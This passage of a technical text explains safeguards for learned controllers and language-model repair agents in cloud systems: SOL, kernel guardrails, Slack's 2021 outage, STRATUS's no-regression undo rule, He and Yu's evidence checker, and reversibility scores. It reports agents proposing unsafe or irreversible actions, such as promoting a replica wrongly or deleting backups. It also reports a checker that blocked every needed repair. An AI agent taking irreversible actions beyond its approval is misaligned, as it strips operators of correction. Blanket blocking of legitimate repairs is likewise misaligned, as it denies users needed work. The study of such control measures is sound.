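2. It checked the chosen action against the operators' constraints in the cloud, and the data centre's own control system checked it again on site.
3. The cloud software and the equipment stayed in constant communication.
4. A monitor watched continuously for broken safety constraints.
5. If the system did break one, control passed automatically to a neutral state.
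6. The handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.
7. Ordinary rules stood ready as a backup.
8. Operators could override the software at any time.

The second check lets the local system reject an action outside its own limits even if the message arrives late or a fault in the cloud software skips the first check. But both checks can pass a harmful action if they use the same faulty thermometer.

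Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings, and planned to widen the range later. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured this improvement against past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of it. The commercial cooling trials of 2022 used a fairer, day-by-day comparison.

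It is unclear from public sources whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao describe predictions followed by a constrained choice and never use the term, although the term was used in the 2022 trials for a controller based on Google's. Gamble and Gao also do not report whether the system ever tried uncertain actions to learn from them, which matters more to a designer than the label.

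### SOL's safeguards

Wang and colleagues built similar protections into SOL, Microsoft's framework for controllers that learn on the cloud servers they manage. SOL splits each controller into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, discards readings that fail a check, updates the model and sends predictions, each with an expiry time. The action loop uses a fresh prediction if one is available and otherwise takes a safe action after a fixed wait. The separation is useful because customers' work has priority on these servers, so the learning software may get no processor time for a while.

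SOL also tests the model's accuracy regularly. If the model fails a test, SOL withholds its predictions and sends cautious default ones instead, but keeps training the model so that it can recover. A separate check measures only the effects on customers or the server, whatever the state of the model. Every controller must also come with a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server, even if the controller has crashed. An operator can run this function without understanding how the controller works.

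Wang and colleagues built three controllers with SOL:

| | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Processor speed, every second | How many idle processor cores to lend out, every 25 milliseconds | Which data to keep in fast memory, every 38 seconds |
| Data it discards | Counter readings outside the possible range | Readings taken while customers were using all their cores | Failed memory scans |
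| Sign of a bad model | Higher speeds bring less reward than normal speed should | Customers too often run out of idle cores | The scans miss over 25% of memory accesses in a sample |
| If predictions are late | Return to normal speed after 5 seconds | Return all cores after 100 milliseconds | Leave the data where it is |
| Check on effects | If the processor does little useful work, return to normal speed | If customers wait too long for a core, return all cores | If over 20% of accesses go to slow memory, move the busiest data back |

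SmartHarvest discards some accurate readings. When customers use all eight of their cores, for example, the reading is eight whether they needed eight or twelve. A model trained on such readings would learn to underestimate demand and lend out too many cores. In one test, training on them made customers' slowest responses up to 40% slower, compared with well under 10% when SmartHarvest discarded them.

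The researchers tested SOL by breaking the controllers on purpose. They made SmartOverclock's model always choose the highest speed on a disk-bound workload, which gains nothing from a faster processor. Power draw rose by 268% without the model check and by 18% with it. Some of the remaining increase may have come from exploration, which continues while the model is failing the check. The same broken model did no harm on a workload that benefits from higher speeds, so a test of the safeguards has to use a workload where the fault does harm.

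In another test, they delayed SmartOverclock's predictions by 30 seconds just as a workload went idle. A version that waited for the next prediction used 36% more power, and the version that returned to normal speed after 5 seconds used 3% more. When 5% of the counter readings were impossible values, performance fell by 17% without the data check and not at all with it.

The SmartMemory tests show why checking the effects alone is not enough. On a workload designed to be hard to learn, the controller met its fast-memory target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the check on effects, it could correct a single bad decision immediately, but it took minutes to recover when the model was wrong for several rounds in a row, because the model kept making new bad decisions. The accuracy check stopped those decisions before they took effect.

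The researchers ran all these tests on one server, with faults they chose. The safeguards needed little extra code. SmartHarvest took 1,990 lines in SOL, compared with 1,900 for an earlier version that lacked the full set.

### Guardrails for several controllers at once

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise SOL for tying its checks and responses to individual controllers. A check inside SmartHarvest cannot easily enforce a property that several controllers affect, such as a fair division of processor time. They also object that SOL leaves too much work to developers, who have to write each performance check themselves.

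Proposed guardrails run in the operating system's kernel, outside the controllers. A developer specifies a property, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The properties can cover bad inputs, illegal outputs, unstable decisions (where a tiny change in the readings causes a large change in the action), and decisions that take more time than they save. The system can respond by logging the problem, retraining the learned policy, replacing it with a trusted one, or stopping less important tasks to free up resources.

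Their example is a guardrail for LinnOS, which predicts whether a disk will be slow to respond so that the system can use another copy of the data. The guardrail checks once a second how often LinnOS has mistakenly sent a request to a slow disk, and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their test, average response times fell once the model was off. This single demonstration of a proposed framework is much weaker evidence than the SOL experiments.

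Saxena and colleagues warn that guardrails can trigger one another. In the web service, one guardrail might raise c when responses are slow, and another might lower it when the database's processors are overloaded. If both problems have the same cause, c could go up and down indefinitely. A single list of priorities would prevent this, for example by blocking any increase in c while the database is overloaded.

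A monitor can also switch back and forth between the controller and the fallback. SOL restarts a controller's action loop as soon as the unsafe behaviour stops. But the behaviour usually stops because the fallback has taken over, which doesn't show that the controller has recovered. The LinnOS rule avoids this because it never turns the model back on. The web service's owner could keep the controller in shadow mode after a switch to the fallback, and return control to it only when its proposals have looked reasonable for a day and a person agrees.

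### Slack's outage of January 2021

A controller can stay within all its limits and still do harm if a measurement no longer indicates what the designer assumed. The messaging service Slack was unavailable for part of the morning of 4 January 2021, the first working day of the year. According to Slack's report, traffic after the holidays overloaded a part of Amazon's network that connected Slack's systems, and that part began to lose data.

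Slack's autoscaler added and removed web servers based on how busy their processors were and how many of their worker threads were in use. A thread handles one request at a time. As the network got worse, threads spent more time waiting for replies, so the processors had less to do. The autoscaler treated this as spare capacity and removed servers just as Slack needed them. This also abruptly disconnected some engineers who were logged in to those servers to investigate the problem.

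Soon so many threads were waiting that the autoscaler, acting on the second measurement, tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 in the morning. The service that prepares new servers depended on the same failing network, and it hit a limit on open files and an Amazon quota. Most of the new servers never became usable, but they still counted towards the group's maximum size and filled it, even though Slack had set that maximum at several times its normal peak. Engineers had to switch off removals by hand, repair the preparation service and clear out the broken servers. By 9:15 Slack had enough working servers to be slow but usable.

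Slack's dashboards and alerts had also failed, because they reached their databases through the overloaded network. The first warning came from an outside monitoring service. A monitor that shares a network, login system or power supply with the controller may fail with it, so at least one alarm should share none of these. That alarm should also go off when the monitor stops reporting, since silence could mean either that all is well or that the monitor is down.

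The web service could make the same mistake if it measured load by the requests it completes. Suppose 3,000 requests arrive each second, but a slow database lets the servers complete only 1,500. The spare-capacity rule would allow the controller to cut the service to 23 servers, when the true load requires 38. The service should count requests as they arrive, and the monitor should block the removal of servers whenever arrivals and completions differ by more than a few percent.

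Slack's load balancers normally send no requests to servers that fail their health checks. When a large share of servers fail at once, however, the balancers switch to a "panic mode" that ignores the checks and spreads requests over all the servers. This safeguard worked when the network was causing health checks to fail, because many of the servers could still handle requests.

### Agents that repair systems, and the rule of no regression

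A language-model agent that repairs a failing system has to act when measurements are least reliable. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of language-model agents for cloud systems and a rule to keep their repairs from making things worse. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and these two can only read data. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

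The rule uses a severity score,

S = w₁A + w₂V + w₃U,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, U the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. For each repair, STRATUS goes through these steps:

1. Record the state of the system and its severity.
2. Run at most 20 commands.
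3. If the severity is no higher than before, keep the changes.
4. Otherwise, undo them all.

Every repair therefore ends with a severity no higher than it started with, so a series of repairs can't leave the system worse than the agents found it. Severity may still rise during a repair. In one example, it rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a machine, then falls to 9. In another, a faulty software version raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and customers experience that severity until the undo returns it to 15.

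The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS enforces the first assumption for its own agents, but it can't prevent a separate autoscaler from acting during a repair. To support the second, it records each resource's state before changing it and restores the recorded states in reverse order. It refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

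The guarantee also covers only what the score measures, so it doesn't cover a deleted backup. Because the score is a weighted sum, a reduction in one harm can offset an increase in another. If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears three minor alerts but breaks two machines lowers the score by 1, and STRATUS keeps it. The owner should add separate conditions for harms that no improvement elsewhere could justify.

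On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to its undo feature, which lets it try a repair, reverse it and try another. A safeguard that reverses mistakes can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer.

### The checker that blocked every repair

He and Yu check the evidence for a repair before it starts. Suppose a database has a primary copy that accepts changes and two replicas, and the primary stops answering. If it has crashed, the right repair is to promote a replica. If it is healthy but cut off by a network fault, promoting a replica creates two primaries that accept conflicting changes. A failed health check doesn't show which of these happened. Five agents that read the same failed check still have only one piece of evidence.

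Their system counts physically separate sources of evidence, not agents. For the database, these are the health check, a management connection that uses a different route, and the store that records which copy is in charge. The system keeps every possible explanation until enough separate sources contradict it, and allows only actions that would be safe under all the remaining explanations. If no action qualifies, it gathers more readings or calls a person.

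In a trial with five language models and 40 incidents, the first version of the checker allowed no unsafe actions, whereas a debate among the models allowed three. But it was useless in practice, because 19 of the incidents needed a repair and it blocked all 19. It rejected 140 of the agents' 284 arguments, including 95 valid ones that it discarded because the agents that wrote them had voted to wait or investigate. It also ran none of the 549 extra checks that the agents asked for.

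He and Yu replayed the agents' answers with changes to the software. Accepting valid arguments regardless of how the agent had voted raised the number of repairs to 5. Running extra checks and filling in reasoning steps that the agents had left out raised the number to 19, still with no unsafe actions.

They then tested live models on 36 new incidents, running each incident five times with each of three groups of agents. In the 465 runs where the system's assumptions held, it allowed no unsafe actions and 133 of 135 useful repairs. In the 75 runs where the researchers deliberately made an assumption false, for example by leaving the true explanation off the list, it allowed 47 unsafe actions. The 465 runs repeat only 31 incidents, which He and Yu wrote themselves, so the results are weaker evidence than 465 independent incidents would provide.

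Another experiment tested the software that fills in missing reasoning steps. It recovered all 20 repairs that the checker had wrongly blocked. But in an incident where one of the trusted rules was wrong, it allowed an unsafe action in all 20 runs. Without the software, the model had never acted in that incident. He and Yu leave the software off by default because an agent's failure to act sometimes accidentally protects against a mistake in the rules.

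Anyone evaluating a monitor should ask both how many harmful actions it blocked and how many useful ones it let through. Operators are likely to switch off a monitor that blocks every repair during an outage, just when they need its protection.

### Actions that cannot be undone

*CASEL* (2026) points out that two actions can have the same 20% chance of being wrong but very different consequences. A mistaken search is easy to repeat, while a mistaken transfer of money may be impossible to reverse. A monitor based only on the agent's confidence does not distinguish between them.

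*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines reversibility with the size of the effect in one score,

C = 1 − (B ÷ Bₘₐₓ)(1 − r),

where B is the predicted extent of the disruption, Bₘₐₓ is the largest extent among the actions under consideration, and r is how easily the action can be reversed. Returning to an earlier configuration has an r of 0.90, redirecting traffic 0.30 and restarting a service 0.10. The researchers set these values using 30 recoveries that they had labelled by hand. The software acts alone if C is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A restart with half the largest disruption scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so it needs approval, while a return to an earlier configuration scores at least 0.90 and never does.

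The score is a poor guide for completely irreversible actions. An action with an r of zero still passes if its disruption is no more than 40% of the largest. If B counts running services, deleting a backup has a B of zero and gets a perfect score of 1. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an agent for security incidents, has a stricter rule. The agent may take only reversible actions on its own, and it must supply a script to reverse each one. Permanent changes require a person's approval. Making the web service's backups a protected resource is an even stronger safeguard.

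Even a reversible action is hard to undo if nobody knows whether it happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that updates a support ticket and never receives the reply. Retrying may apply the update twice, but assuming success may leave it unapplied. In the web service, repeating "add 4 servers" could add 8, whereas repeating "set the number of servers to 24" has no further effect. Commands should therefore give the final value and the settings' version number. After a lost reply, the gateway should first read the current settings. Until it has, it should assume the command succeeded when checking the connection limit and failed when checking spare capacity.

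Agents are not yet good at this kind of recovery. In *UndoBench* (2026), they recovered from an injected fault in 46.7% of test runs, counting only tasks they had completed without a fault. Few systems give agents a way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found any way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered effects on outside systems.

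An undo also restores the old settings without reversing the effects of the change. If the gateway replaces ten servers it removed by mistake, that doesn't recover the requests that failed in the meantime, and the new servers start with empty caches.

### Fallbacks that inherit a bad state

A fallback that works well in normal conditions may do harm in the state the controller leaves behind. Promoting a replica is a standard response to a failed database, but it is the wrong one if the primary is only cut off. SmartMemory responds to too many slow accesses by moving data back to fast memory, which doesn't work if the controller has already filled fast memory.

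The web service could fall back to the rule of load ÷ 100 + 8 servers, with 10 connections each. This rule could fail in three situations, although it seems safe because even 40 servers would use only 400 connections.

The controller might hand over 16 servers with 25 connections each, a total of exactly 400. If the fallback starts 4 more servers before it lowers c, the servers will try to open 500 connections. The fallback has to lower c first and wait until the servers have closed the extra connections.

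Maintenance might have cut the database's limit to 150 connections. At a load of 1,000 requests a second, the fallback's setting would be 18 servers with 10 connections each, or 180 in total, which is over that limit. The fallback must therefore go through the gateway like any other controller. The gateway would reduce c, the number of connections per server, to 8, for a total of 144.

The handover might also come too late. Suppose the load is 1,400 requests a second, with 16 servers ready and none on order. A monitor that watches only for failed requests raises no alarm, because none are failing yet. But the load could reach 2,000 before any new server is ready, and the 16 servers would then fail a fifth of the requests, whatever the fallback did. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent this, so at this load it has to switch while at least 20 servers are ready. This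 threshold comes from the same safe-set calculation that a shield uses, applied to the fallback's rule.

The fallback also needs regular use. A rule that nobody has run for a year may contain an old server address or assume that each server still handles 100 requests a second. The owner could hand control to the fallback for an hour every week, varying the time of day, and check that the service stays within its limits during both handovers. Some of these drills should start from awkward but safe states, such as 16 servers with 25 connections each, because a real alarm is unlikely to come when the service is in its usual state.
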